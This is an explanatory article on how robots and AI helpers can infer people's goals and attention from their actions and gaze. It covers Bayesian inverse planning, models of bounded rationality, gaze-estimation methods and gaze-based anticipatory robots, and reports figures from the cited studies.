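# Inferring human intentions and attention from behaviour to help with shared tasks

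## How a helper can work out what a person wants from what they do

Intention inference means working out a person's goal from their visible behaviour. Robotics researchers study it because a machine that did it well could help with a shared task without waiting for orders, and psychologists are interested in it because people do it all day with little effort.

If a person takes two forks out of a kitchen drawer, a robot could fetch two plates, guessing that the person is laying the table. It could open the dishwasher, in case someone put the forks away dirty. Or it could wait, since people also use forks to beat eggs. Plates would get in the way of someone who is washing up, but if the robot waits until the person's goal is obvious, there will be little left to help with.

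When a person lays out forks, the mental states behind the action can't be seen. The person's *goal* is the state of the world they are trying to bring about, such as two places set at the table. Their *intention* is what they are committed to doing, which may be much narrower, such as laying out the forks now and the plates next. Their *attention* is where they are looking or what they are taking in at a given moment. Their *belief* is what they take to be true, rightly or wrongly; they may think the plates are in the cupboard when the plates are in the dishwasher. Statisticians call these *latent variables*, meaning quantities that appear in a model but that nobody observes. The *helper* (the robot or AI agent that watches and assists) has to infer them from what it can observe.

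Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2023) call the notion of intention "complicated and ill defined" in their review of the field, *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*. They note that researchers use the term for strategies, choices of object and preferences.

### Bayes' rule for goals

Most of the probabilistic work starts from Bayes' rule. The helper has a list of the person's possible goals. For each one, it needs the probability of that goal before the person did anything and the probability of the observed actions if the person had that goal.

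P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The term on the left is the *posterior*, the probability of the goal once the helper has taken the actions into account. P(actions | goal) is the *likelihood* and P(goal) is the *prior*. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the helper multiplies the likelihood by the prior for every goal on the list, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one.

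Suppose the list has two goals, laying the table and washing up, each with a prior of 0.5. The person performs three actions, each with probability 0.8 if they are laying the table and 0.2 if they are washing up. After one action, the posterior for laying the table is 0.80. After two, the likelihoods are 0.64 and 0.04, and the posterior is 0.94. After three, the likelihoods are 0.512 and 0.008, and the posterior is 0.985. Confidence builds quickly because each action multiplies the odds by four. A low prior can slow this. If the person is nine times more likely to be washing up at this hour, the prior for laying the table is 0.1, and the posteriors after the same three actions are 0.31, 0.64 and 0.88.

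The example treats the three actions as independent once the goal is fixed, but real actions rarely are. Someone who has picked up one fork will probably pick up a second whatever their goal is, so a helper that counts the second fork as independent evidence will assign too high a probability to the goal it infers.

The helper must still decide whether to act on its posterior. Suppose, using invented numbers, that fetching plates saves the person 20 seconds if the guess is right and delays them by 30 if it is wrong. Fetching then saves time on average once the probability of table-laying exceeds 0.6, so one observed action is enough. If a wrong guess causes a 100-second delay, the threshold rises to about 0.83, and the helper should wait until it has seen the second action.

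Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the helper's list, so if the person is beating eggs and no goal on the list involves eggs, the helper can become almost certain of a wrong goal. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) criticises existing goal-inference helpers for needing the full set of possible goals in advance, as well as records of past actions labelled with the true goal.

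### A roughly rational person

The likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2 have to come from somewhere. Counting would do, if someone had watched enough people pursue every goal in every kitchen. The alternative is to assume that people tend to do what serves their goals, and to calculate how probable each action then is. The standard formula is the *softmax*:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

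Here the value of an action measures how well it serves the goal. Often it is the negative of the remaining cost, so an action that leaves five steps has a higher value than one that leaves six. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes β, the *rationality parameter*, as ranging from zero, where the person chooses completely at random, to infinity, where they always choose the best option.

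If one route to the cupboard is a step shorter than another, the model gives the shorter route a probability of 0.73 when β is 1 and 0.993 when β is 5. The 0.8 in the worked example corresponds to a β of about 1.4. β therefore also determines how much a helper learns from each movement. If β is high, seeing the person take one step away from the plates nearly rules out table-laying, but if β is low, the helper needs to see many such steps to reach the same conclusion.

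Researchers also call this model noisy rationality, or *Boltzmann rationality* after the physicist whose formula it uses. It is appealing partly because a computer can work out the value of every action from just a map of the kitchen and a goal, which leaves only β to choose.

### Inverse planning and the maze experiments

*Inverse planning* reverses the usual direction of planning, from goal to actions, by finding the goal that would have led a roughly rational planner to act as the person did. In practice, this means using the softmax as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people's judgements about goals follow the same calculation.

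Participants in three experiments watched a small circle, which the instructions described as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze with three possible destinations marked A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The first experiment used 99 clips that paused partway, and 16 people rated how likely each destination was. In the second, another 16 people saw a whole path and then judged which destination the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw one or more complete journeys and predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting place.

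Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models. The first assumed a single fixed goal, the second allowed the goal to change along the way, and the third allowed a subgoal, such as a stop at the market on the way home. The fourth was a simple heuristic that used only the latest move and favoured whatever the alien had just moved towards. The table gives each model's correlation with people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relation.

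| Model | Judging during the journey | Judging afterwards | Predicting a new journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The heuristic has no memory, but its score of 0.96 is only weak evidence against inverse planning, because most of the clips were easy and all four models agree on easy clips. In the more informative clips, the alien walked around a wall that had a gap in it. Had it been heading for B, it would have gone through the gap. Some steps later, when its latest move suited A and B equally well, people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The three planning models reproduced this judgment, but the heuristic did not.

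No single model of goals matched people's judgments best in every case. People allowed for a change of mind when they judged a single journey, and for a subgoal when they had seen several journeys detour through the same place. A helper would need both models, because a person who goes to the fridge on the way to the table may have changed plans or may be fetching the butter, which call for different help.

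In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model did best with β at 0.5 and the changing-goal model with β at 2, even though the alien's paths were the same. The fixed-goal model couldn't represent a change of mind, so it had to treat detours as noise, which made every step less informative about the goal.

These results may not fully carry over to a helper. The correlations measure agreement with human observers, who can be wrong. The experimenters drew the paths, the destinations were labelled with letters on the screen, and the models assumed that the alien could see the whole maze, so that its beliefs matched the world. Baker and colleagues also suggest that people may act unusually close to the optimum when finding their way around. Still, the general result has held up in other settings. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), 60 people judged which of two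 arrangements of blocks an agent was aiming for, or which first action had led to a given arrangement, and a model of the agent's planning correlated with their judgements at 0.88.

A language model can also supply the likelihood in place of a conventional planner. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that builds a structure with a human partner whose target it cannot see. For each candidate target, a language model generates the actions a person would plausibly take and compares them with what the partner has done. The robot uses the result as the likelihood and updates its beliefs about the target each time the partner places or removes a block.

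### Going straight from behaviour to a goal, or to a group

A neural network can infer a person's goal without a model of the person. Its designers collect recordings of people at work, label each one with the goal, and train the network to turn observations directly into a probability for each goal. According to Hoffman and colleagues, this approach makes fewer explicit assumptions, handles more complicated relations between behaviour and goal, and tends to be more accurate than basic versions of the sequential Bayesian methods. But it needs good recordings of people, which are hard to collect, especially in specialised settings, and it is difficult or impossible to see why a large network gave a particular answer. A planner also has an advantage in an unfamiliar kitchen. Once it has the location of the cutlery, it can recompute every likelihood, whereas a network trained only on examples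 with forks in drawers may fail to infer why a person is reaching into a jar.

Unlike both of these approaches, *clustering* doesn't need someone to specify the goals. It sorts unlabelled recordings into groups by similarity, in the hope that the groups match intentions. In one example from the review by Hoffman and colleagues, a robot's designers grouped people's walking paths into typical patterns of movement, which the robot then used to predict where a person would go next. A common version is the mixture model, which treats each recording as the product of one of several hidden sources and which researchers usually fit by a procedure called expectation-maximisation. However, similar movements can serve different goals. Someone carrying a plate to the sink looks much the same as someone carrying a plate to the table until they turn. Even a clean group has no label, so a person still has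 to look at it and decide what it means.

### Measuring the inference and the help

Researchers often describe a household goal as a list of conditions, or *predicates*, such as "two plates on the dinner table". A helper may infer only some of these conditions correctly, and counting the correct ones doesn't show how many it missed or wrongly added. *Precision* is the share of the inferred conditions that belong to the goal. When it is low, the helper does things the person didn't want, such as putting out extra plates. *Recall* is the share of the goal's conditions that the helper inferred. When it is low, the helper leaves work undone. If the goal has four conditions and the helper infers five, three of them correctly, precision is 3/5, or 0.60, and recall is 3/4, or 0.75. The *F1 score* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.67 in this example, and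 it is low if either one is low.

*Speedup* measures how much faster the task gets done with the helper than without. It is the time the person takes alone divided by the time with the helper, minus one. A task that takes 100 steps alone and 80 with help has a speedup of 25 per cent, although the time saved is 20 per cent. A helper that slows the person down has a negative speedup, however good its F1 score.

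### The objection that people do not plan like this

People are forgetful, habitual and short-sighted, but inverse planning assumes that they mostly aren't. This assumption is likely to fail for everyday behaviour. In *Creature of Habit*, Ersche, Lim and colleagues (2017), who developed a questionnaire on routines, observe that people buy the same foods, cook with the same spices and sit in the same place at the table, and barely remember the details when asked. A person whose partner is away for the night may take out two forks out of habit. A helper that assumes the action is rational would treat it as good evidence that two people are having dinner.

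The oldest way to account for people's mistakes is to model them as noisily rational. A lower β allows for occasional mistakes, and random ones average out over many actions. Habits don't average out, because they repeat the same deviation. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who has walked to work by route A for four days although route B is shorter. Given the destination and the distances, the softmax model still predicts route B on the fifth day with high confidence, because it treats each day's deviation as an independent error. Laidlaw and Dragan then tested the model on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchen layouts, it predicted the players' next actions no better than chance.

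Their own model still uses a softmax, but applies it to policies, which are rules for what to do in every situation. It assumes that a person first settles on a policy, and that better policies are more probable. Seeing someone take route A then raises the probability of every policy that includes route A. In Overcooked, this model predicted people nearly as well as one trained on a large set of human games, although it had only the current game, under three minutes long, to learn from. It also made for a better partner, at least with a simulated player. The goal was known in these tests, so they show that people's habits are predictable, but not how well a helper could infer a goal from those habits.

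Fitting β to each person helps somewhat. In simulations, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found a benefit from estimating β first, but also found biases that no value of β could reproduce. *Human irrationality* (2021) attributes the problem more to using the wrong model than to irrationality itself. When a simulated robot was given the type of irrationality, the irrationality sometimes made inference harder and sometimes easier. Assuming softmax rationality regardless of the type harmed inference far more than the differences between types did. In one example, a short-sighted agent heads for a poor reward nearby because it cannot see the better one further off. A robot that assumes softmax rationality would infer that the agent values the two about equally.

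A more ambitious approach is to model the person's planning as limited. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, describe a person who searches for a plan only up to a randomly drawn limit, carries out the partial plan they have, and then plans again from wherever they end up. Because they plan only part of the way, they can make mistakes, such as using their only key on the nearest door and then finding that they needed it for another. The observer keeps many guesses about the person's goal and plan, and uses a technique called particle filtering to reweight them as it sees each new action.

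The most relevant test used ten paths through a maze of doors, keys and coloured gems, six of which involved backtracking or failure. The model's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with those of human observers. The correlation was only 0.51 for an inverse-planning baseline with softmax noise in the actions, partly because it treats undoing one's own steps as ordinary noise. When the agent turned back to collect a forgotten key, people changed their minds about which gem it wanted, but the baseline's inferences stayed the same. Only eight people took part, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

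The accuracy results are more mixed. Three-quarters of the way along a path, the method of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ranked the right gem first in 74 per cent of cases. The ordinary baseline scored 33 per cent, which is chance, because the maze was too large for its calculation to finish properly. The baseline reached 80 per cent when it was given the paths in advance as a shortcut. In a tiny taxi world, where the calculation was easy, the baseline scored 92 per cent and the method 67. Much of the method's advantage is therefore speed, which a helper does need. The imperfect paths in these tests also came from the same kind of planner that the method assumes. On paths from five real people, the method still ranked the right goal first in 79 per cent of the gem problems and 73 per cent of a word-building task. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues,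 2021) adds two further kinds of error, confusing a goal with a similar one and carrying out an action wrongly, which would cover the cook who reaches for salt and picks up sugar.

How far ahead people think also varies from person to person and from day to day. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) treat this planning budget as a latent variable and infer it together with what the person wants. They object that the softmax depends only on how good an action is and ignores how hard it was to discover. Someone who would rather have the good plates may settle for the everyday ones because finding the good ones takes too much thought, and an observer using the softmax will mistake this for a preference for the everyday plates.

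With simulated agents in a maze, the method predicted 44 per cent of next moves, against 20 per cent for the softmax model, and it recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly. With real people it had almost no advantage. In chess it scored 44.2 per cent, against 43.8 per cent for a model that varied a different search setting. In a game of describing colours to a partner, the budget model and the softmax model were within a percentage point of each other, and which did better depended on how the researchers grouped the games. The inferred budgets were still plausible, since they rose with a chess player's rating and with the time allowed per move. Knowing a person's budget may be more useful to a helper than the extra accuracy, because someone who cannot see the later steps of a task could use a hint at the start, while someone who can will probably want to be left alone.

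Forgetfulness is harder, because a person may plan well but leave out part of the scene. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who attends to only some of the objects on the road and plans as if the others were not there. For example, a driver who tends to overlook ice drives straight across it. An observer who assumes the driver has seen everything has to conclude that the driver likes ice. A standard method that was allowed to draw that conclusion still fitted the behaviour poorly. The paper's own method estimated simulated drivers' biases from about 12 minutes of driving each, in scenes taken from real traffic. It has not yet been tested on human drivers, and in a simpler grid world it had trouble estimating some biases, such as a tendency to ignore parked cars.

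Banerjee and colleagues also assumed that they knew what the driver wanted. A helper in a kitchen knows neither what the person wants nor what they have noticed, and the same few actions often fit several combinations of the two. A person who walks past the plates may not need plates, or may not have seen them. To tell these apart, the helper needs evidence about attention beyond the person's choice of actions. The most obvious source is the direction of the person's head and eyes.

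## Estimating where a person is looking from posture and room layout

A camera across a room can usually see a person's head but not their eyes. Suppose it records 1,920 pixels across a view five metres wide. An iris is about 12 mm wide, so it covers fewer than five pixels. If the person turns their eyes by 10 degrees, their gaze moves about 35 cm along a worktop two metres away, but the iris moves only about 2 mm, which is less than one pixel. Someone cooking may also have their back to the camera.

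Head direction is only a rough substitute for gaze direction. People often turn their head and eyes together, but the two can differ by as much as 35 degrees in either direction, according to *Tracking Gaze and Visual Focus of Attention* (2017). *Inferring Human Attention by Learning Latent Intentions* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2017) supplements head direction with whole-body posture, the layout of the room, and a guess at why the person is looking.

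### Why a person looks at something

The idea of guessing why a person is looking at something comes from Michael Land, Neil Mennie and Jennifer Rusted, who in 1999 sorted people's fixations in everyday activities into four roles. Someone getting a drink of water looks around to *locate* the mug, looks at it to *direct* a hand towards it, looks at the water dispenser to *guide* the mug into place, and then watches the mug to *check* whether it is full.

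A person's gaze sweeps across the table when they are locating the dispenser and stays still when they are checking the mug. Checking a book also produces a steady gaze, so Wei and colleagues reasoned that a model could learn one rule for checking and apply it to any activity. In their model, an intention is therefore a hidden reason for looking at something, and it can change from one video frame to the next.

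### Body directions, cubes and a hidden intention

The videos came from a Kinect, a camera that also measures depth and tracks the positions of a person's joints. The method first aligns each person's skeleton of joints to a standard one, so that build and position make less difference. It then calculates eight directions from the joints, including the way the head and shoulders face and the direction from the head to the hands, since people tend to look at what they are handling.

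The depth readings show where the surfaces in the room are, and the method divides these into small cubes called *voxels*. The person is looking at the voxel where a line from the head in the direction of gaze meets the scene. The heights of the surrounding voxels and their distances from the head are further evidence about the person's intention.

Let *y*ₜ be the direction of gaze in frame *t*, and φₜ the eight body directions. Two equations connect them:

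*y*ₜ = *A* *y*ₜ₋₁ + noise

φₜ = *C* *y*ₜ + noise

In the first equation, gaze depends on where the person was looking a moment ago. The matrix *A* and the amount of noise depend on the previous and current intentions, so the model can learn that gaze barely moves during a check but may jump during a search. The second equation gives the posture expected for a given gaze direction, and *C* and its noise depend on the current intention. A table gives the probability of each intention following another, and a classifier estimates the current intention from the body directions and the cubes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole sequence of gaze directions and intentions.

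Knowing why someone is looking makes it easier to tell where they are looking, and vice versa, so the method searches for both at once. In each frame, it uses the body directions to choose one cube as a first guess, adds the surrounding cubes as candidates, and pairs each candidate with each possible intention. In a hypothetical case with 27 candidates and four intentions, there would be 108 pairs per frame and 108¹⁰⁰ possible sequences in a 100-frame video. Dynamic programming makes the search manageable by keeping only the most probable sequence leading to each pair in a frame. It can discard the others because what comes next depends only on the latest pair. In this example, that takes about 1.2 million comparisons. However, if the first guess is far from the true target, the right cube will not be among the candidates.

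### Learning intentions that nobody labelled

Annotators marked where the person was looking in the training videos, but not what the person intended. Wei and colleagues first used *k-means*, a simple clustering method, to sort the frames into groups with similar postures and surroundings. They treated each group as an intention and fitted the model to these initial labels. They then used the model to find the most probable sequence of intentions in each video, refitted it to the new labels, and repeated these two steps until the results stopped changing. This is a variant of expectation-maximisation that uses only the most probable sequence in each round.

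This procedure favours the groups that make the recorded gaze and posture most probable, whether or not they match the four roles that Land and colleagues described.

### How accurate the estimates were

The whole dataset consisted of 150 videos of volunteers doing 14 everyday activities, such as mopping a floor, fetching water and using a microwave. Annotators marked the gaze targets by hand in a three-dimensional reconstruction of each scene, so the ground truth is based on human judgement, not eye-tracker readings.

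Wei and colleagues measured the error in direction as the distance between the tips of two arrows of length one, one pointing in the estimated direction and the other in the true direction. For an angle θ between the arrows, this distance is 2 sin(θ/2), so 0.60 corresponds to about 35 degrees. The conversions in the table are approximate because the errors are averages.

| Method | Direction error | In degrees | Location error |
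|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 0.60 | 35 | 0.79 |
| Linear regression | 0.63 | 37 | 0.84 |
| Kalman filter | 0.66 | 39 | 0.89 |

The location errors are probably in metres, the unit that the same group used a year later. An error of 35 degrees is large, equal to 1.4 metres at a distance of two metres. For comparison, in the data used for *FlexGaze* (2026), always guessing the average gaze direction gave an error of 37.68 degrees, while automatically generated labels were off by 15.93 degrees. This comparison is rough because the two datasets differ in how widely people look around.

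The Kalman filter also models gaze as moving smoothly from frame to frame, but it does not model intentions, and Wei and colleagues credit their method's improvement over the filter to this difference. They may be right, but their full method also used the heights and distances of the cubes, while the two baselines used only body directions. No experiment separated the effect of modelling intentions from the effect of this extra information.

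The results for individual activities are also less convincing than the overall figures. In six of the 14 activities, at least one baseline estimated direction more accurately than the full method. The method's largest gain by far came in one activity, apparently using a lift, where its error was 0.63, compared with 0.80 for the regression. With all activities weighted equally, the average error is 0.595 for the method and 0.609 for the regression. Without the lift activity, the averages are 0.592 and 0.594.

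Wei and colleagues scored only the model's predictions of attention. They did not compare the learned intentions with what people were trying to do, or say how many intentions the model used. A learned intention might correspond to checking an object, or it might just group the frames in which someone is bending over a low surface. Either would help to predict gaze, but a helper could use only the first to understand why the person was looking.

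### Giving the intentions names

A year later the group tested intentions directly in *Where and Why Are They Looking?* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2018). They combined the four roles with particular objects and actions to make 70 intentions, such as locating the mop or checking the microwave, and labelled every frame by hand. The data consisted of 809 videos of 14 volunteers doing 14 kinds of task. The method still relied on a camera across the room, and the researchers used recordings from the volunteers' eye-tracking glasses only to mark the true gaze targets.

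The method searches for the combination of task, intentions, gaze directions and objects that best fits the whole video. The fit depends on the person's posture, what is visible at the point they seem to be looking at, which objects are present, and where people usually look relative to those objects. Each task has its own set of possible intentions.

The method chose the right label from 70 options for 40 per cent of frames. It reached 34 per cent using posture alone and 7 per cent using only the patch of the image around the gaze target. What a person is looking at is weak evidence of why they are looking, since someone looking at a mug may be searching for it, reaching for it or checking it. Gaze was more useful when combined with objects. Detected objects alone identified the task in 50 per cent of videos, and adding their positions relative to the person's gaze raised this to 66 per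 cent. The full method reached 73 per cent.

The direction error was 0.475, or about 27 degrees, against 31 degrees for the best baseline. The group's error a year earlier was 35 degrees, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the videos were different and the simple regression also did better on the new ones. The location error was 62.8 cm, only slightly below the best baseline's 65.5 cm and still large enough for a system to mistake a microwave for the kettle beside it.

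### The object that the task requires

Someone walking to a drinking fountain may glance at other things, although the fountain is what they need next. *Learning to infer human attention in daily activities* (Nan, Shu and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines attention as the object that matters for the current step of the task, whether or not the person is looking at it. This is closer to intention than to attention in the usual sense.

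Nan and colleagues' neural network takes seven video frames and the person's skeleton and produces a heat map of where the relevant object is likely to be. They also trained it to recognise the task and the current step, because a person facing a juicer, a pot and a stove could be about to use any of them. A separate program detects the objects in the image, and the method chooses the one with the highest average value on the heat map.

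The researchers trained the network on videos of people working in six virtual kitchens and tested it on two others. It chose the right object in 52 per cent of frames, against 35 per cent for a method that estimates head direction and 48 per cent for a simpler classifier that also used the skeleton. Many of the failures came from the object detector. In the coffee-making task, the detector almost never found the coffee machine, and the network's accuracy was 12 per cent. When the researchers supplied the true outlines of the objects, accuracy rose to 70 per cent on that task and 69 per cent across all tasks. On real videos from the CAD-120 dataset, the network reached 85 per cent and the classifier 79 per cent, though these scenes were simpler and the camera views more alike.

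The scoring was lenient because an answer counted as correct if a line from the person's head through the chosen object also crossed the correct object. A cup standing in front of the right cup could therefore be counted as correct. The comparison with head direction is also somewhat unfair, because a method that estimates which way someone is facing isn't designed to find the object they need. The classifier is a better comparison, and the network beat it by four and six percentage points.

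The new definition also no longer captures whether a person has noticed an object, which a helper needs to know. If a person laying the table walks past the plates without noticing them, the correct answer may still be "plates", so a helper that relied on the definition could not tell that the person had overlooked them.

### Gaze direction when the eyes are hidden

*GA3CE* (Kawana, Shiba and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent counterpart to the 2017 method. It estimates gaze itself, again from posture and the positions of objects, and is designed for people who are far from the camera or facing away. One existing program estimates the 3D positions of the person's joints, and another picks out every object in the scene, whatever its type. The method makes a first estimate of gaze from the appearance of the head.

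The method then moves and rotates the whole scene so that the person's head is at the centre and the first estimate of their gaze points straight ahead. Otherwise, the same person looking at the same cup would produce different numbers from every camera position, and the method's neural network would have to learn each case separately. The method also represents each object's direction and distance separately, because both affect where people look. The network uses these inputs to produce a corrected gaze direction.

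On three benchmarks, the average angular error was 13 to 37 per cent lower than that of leading methods. The model works from single images and does not represent hidden intentions. For each object, the network receives only its position, so it cannot learn that people look at kettles more often than at walls.

### Gaze targets in ordinary video

Most current research uses ordinary images without depth. The program receives an image, usually with a box around one person's head, and marks the point the person is looking at. Researchers measure the error as a distance in the image, counting the image's width and height as one unit each. In a view five metres wide, a sideways error of 0.06 is about 30 cm.

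The strongest model for single images is *PAGE* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026). It processes the whole scene and a close-up of the head separately, then repeatedly exchanges information between the two. The most accurate version is large, but smaller versions trained to imitate it are nearly as accurate and light enough to run on a robot. *LookAnything* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes a more flexible approach, using a small vision-language model trained to answer questions about images. The model can describe in words what the person is looking at, or report that it is outside the picture.

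The table gives errors on two video benchmarks. VideoAttentionTarget uses clips from shows, and ChildPlay uses videos of children playing. Gaze-LLE was a leading specialist model in 2025, and Gemini 3.5 Flash is a general-purpose model from Google.

| | VideoAttentionTarget | ChildPlay |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.138 | 0.111 |
| Gaze-LLE | 0.103 | 0.101 |
| Tang and colleagues | 0.098 | 0.094 |
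| Ye and colleagues | 0.064 | 0.069 |
| Human annotators | 0.051 | 0.048 |

Part of the remaining gap between models and humans comes from how the models are scored. The standard procedure reads the model's answer from a coarse grid and takes the corner of the chosen cell instead of its centre. Ye and colleagues found that correcting this removed 12 to 14 per cent of the gap.

These benchmarks are probably easier than a kitchen seen from the corner of the ceiling. On photographs of shoppers, many of whom face away from the camera, the error of Ye and colleagues' model rose to 0.140. In another of their tests, on people looking at computer screens, one of the smaller versions placed the gaze at the centre of the screen until it had trained on similar examples. A model that guesses the most likely target when the image doesn't show where someone is looking may score well on average, but its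 guess is poor evidence that a particular person has noticed a particular object. Tang and colleagues' model did do well in unfamiliar settings, with an error about 10 per cent lower than Gaze-LLE's on an indoor dataset it had not trained on. They also ran it on a humanoid robot in shopping scenes, but showed examples without measuring its accuracy.

*Gaze World Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also models how gaze moves. The 2017 method made the movement depend on a hidden intention, but this model learns to predict how the scene will change, because events around a person often draw their gaze. It takes two seconds of video and forecasts the next second. On VideoAttentionTarget its error was 0.060, only slightly lower than the 0.063 of a model by Ye and colleagues on the same frames.

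The larger difference was in detecting shifts of gaze from one target to another. Zhang and colleagues used average precision, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed shifts and false alarms. Their model scored 76, against 66 for the best model that located gaze frame by frame. It could also anticipate gaze movement to some extent. Its error in predicting gaze one second ahead was 0.132, compared with 0.158 for assuming that the person would keep looking at the same place. However, the test counted only shifts to or from another person. It would not count a cook looking from the cupboard to the table, so the results may not carry over to someone working alone.

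Even at close range, current methods have difficulty identifying which small object a person is looking at. *Gaze Estimation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a test of off-the-shelf methods on a robot that shares a workspace with a person. The best had an average error of about 10 degrees, and the lowest median error in the workspace was 14.57 cm. With errors that large, a robot often could not tell which of two neighbouring cups a person was looking at, although it might still tell whether they were looking at the workspace or at the robot.

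## Using gaze and field of view to decide what help to give

If a helper knows exactly where a person is looking and sees them look at the salt, it can infer that they want it and pass it over. It can also infer that they now know where the salt is and don't need to be told. Either inference can be wrong, because people look at things they don't want and forget things they have seen.

### Predicting a request from gaze

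*Using gaze patterns to predict task intent in collaboration* (Huang, Andrist and colleagues, 2015) tested the first inference on pairs of people making a toy sandwich. Thirteen pairs sat at a table with 23 ingredients and two slices of bread. One person, the customer, asked aloud for 15 ingredients, one at a time and without pointing. The other picked up each ingredient and put it on the bread. The pair then swapped roles. In this study, the customer's intention was the ingredient they would ask for next. Both people wore eye-tracking glasses accurate to half a degree, which avoided the difficulty of estimating gaze from across a room.

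The researchers kept 276 requests with enough gaze data. Simply choosing the last ingredient the customer had looked at picked out the requested ingredient 65 per cent of the time. A random guess would have been right 4 to 11 per cent of the time, depending on how many ingredients were left.

To improve on this, Huang and colleagues calculated four features for every ingredient the customer had looked at: the number of glances, the length of the first glance, the total looking time, and whether it was the latest ingredient looked at. They used these features to train a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two kinds of example, to distinguish ingredients that customers went on to request from those they only looked at. The classifier gave each ingredient a probability of being requested, which it updated whenever the customer's gaze settled on something new.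 Total looking time was the most informative feature, followed by whether the ingredient was the latest one.

In its standard form, the classifier named an ingredient only if its probability was above 0.5. It made a prediction for 71 per cent of requests, and 86 per cent of those predictions were right. When it had to name the most probable ingredient for every request, it was right 76 per cent of the time. The standard form would suit a helper whose mistakes have serious consequences.

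The correct predictions settled on the right ingredient an average of 1.8 seconds before the customer spoke. A helper would have less time, because the researchers measured from the last change in the prediction, and a helper couldn't know at the time that the prediction wouldn't change again. When the prediction last changed, the probability of the right ingredient averaged only 0.36. Wrong predictions reached an average of 0.43 by the time the customer spoke, so a helper that waited for clearly better odds would have to start later. Accuracy might also be lower with a new customer, because the researchers split their data by request, so the same person's requests could appear in both training and testing.

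### Reaching before the request

A year later, Huang and Mutlu (2016) used the same classifier to control a robot arm that prepared fruit smoothies (*Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*). Each of the 24 participants wore eye-tracking glasses and placed two orders, asking aloud for five fruits from a menu of 12. For one order the robot waited for each request, and for the other it acted on the classifier's predictions.

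The anticipating robot combined its predictions from the last half-second, giving the most recent ones more weight. Once the combined probability of a fruit reached 0.36, it planned a movement towards that fruit. At 0.43 it began to move, and it moved further at higher probabilities. It did not grasp the fruit until the person had asked for it, so a wrong prediction wasted only the time needed to change direction.

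With live participants, the robot predicted the right fruit only 56 per cent of the time, partly because the system misjudged which fruit a person was looking at. It made this mistake in 19 per cent of checks before the task. In 26 of the 53 failures, it had not recorded the person looking at the fruit they then requested.

Anticipation still saved time. The robot grasped the requested fruit 6.3 seconds after the request on average, compared with 8.8 seconds when it waited. Correct predictions saved 3.4 seconds. Even after a wrong prediction the average was 7.4 seconds, because in about half of these cases the robot had reached toward a fruit next to the right one, so its arm was already close. A wrong prediction would not have this advantage if it sent the robot to the wrong cupboard.

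Participants rated the anticipating robot as more aware of what they wanted than the robot that waited (5.1 versus 3.9 on a seven-point scale), but no more intentional. In interviews, eight said they preferred the anticipating robot because it seemed efficient or proactive. Two preferred the robot that waited. One of them found it "freaky" that the anticipating robot could almost guess their choice, and the other had watched it set off in the wrong direction.

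The participants still had to ask for every fruit, so the robot only got a head start on their requests. If it had put its predicted fruit in the blender without waiting, it would have been wrong almost half the time. A more recent system, *Gaze2Act* (2026), also lets the person correct the robot partway through. In one demonstration, the robot moved towards one cup, the person switched targets, and the robot handed over the other cup instead.

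### Looking without wanting

In 23 of the 62 wrong predictions in the sandwich study, the glasses recorded no look at the requested ingredient. Huang and colleagues suggest that some customers had already chosen it while deciding on the previous one. In other cases, customers divided their attention between several ingredients or looked longer at one they then rejected. Someone choosing between two ingredients has to look at both, and a harder choice may make them look longer at the one they don't want.

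People also look at what they are already doing to guide and check it, as Land and colleagues described. *Gaze-based intention estimation*, a review of the field, notes that people do this throughout an action, so a helper that treated every look as a request might bring a second glass to someone still filling the first.

People also look at obstacles. Robohub's *Estimating manipulation intentions to ease teleoperation* (2022) describes an experiment by Anna Belardinelli and colleagues in which people in virtual reality used two robotic grippers to move objects around a cluttered table. Participants sometimes checked nearby obstacles before looking at their target. If a person looks at a pan because it is in the way, the helper should move it aside rather than hand it to them.

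Idle glances are harder to study with these methods. Every recording in the sandwich study ended in a request, so the classifier only had to predict which ingredient the customer wanted, not whether they wanted one. In a kitchen, most glances lead to no request, and a helper that responded to all of them would be a nuisance.

### Adding hand movement to gaze

A person's hands can help show whether they are about to act. *RGB-D Video Generation for Improving Human-to-Robot Object Handover Prediction* tested this on a robot that takes objects from people and must ignore movements that are not offers.

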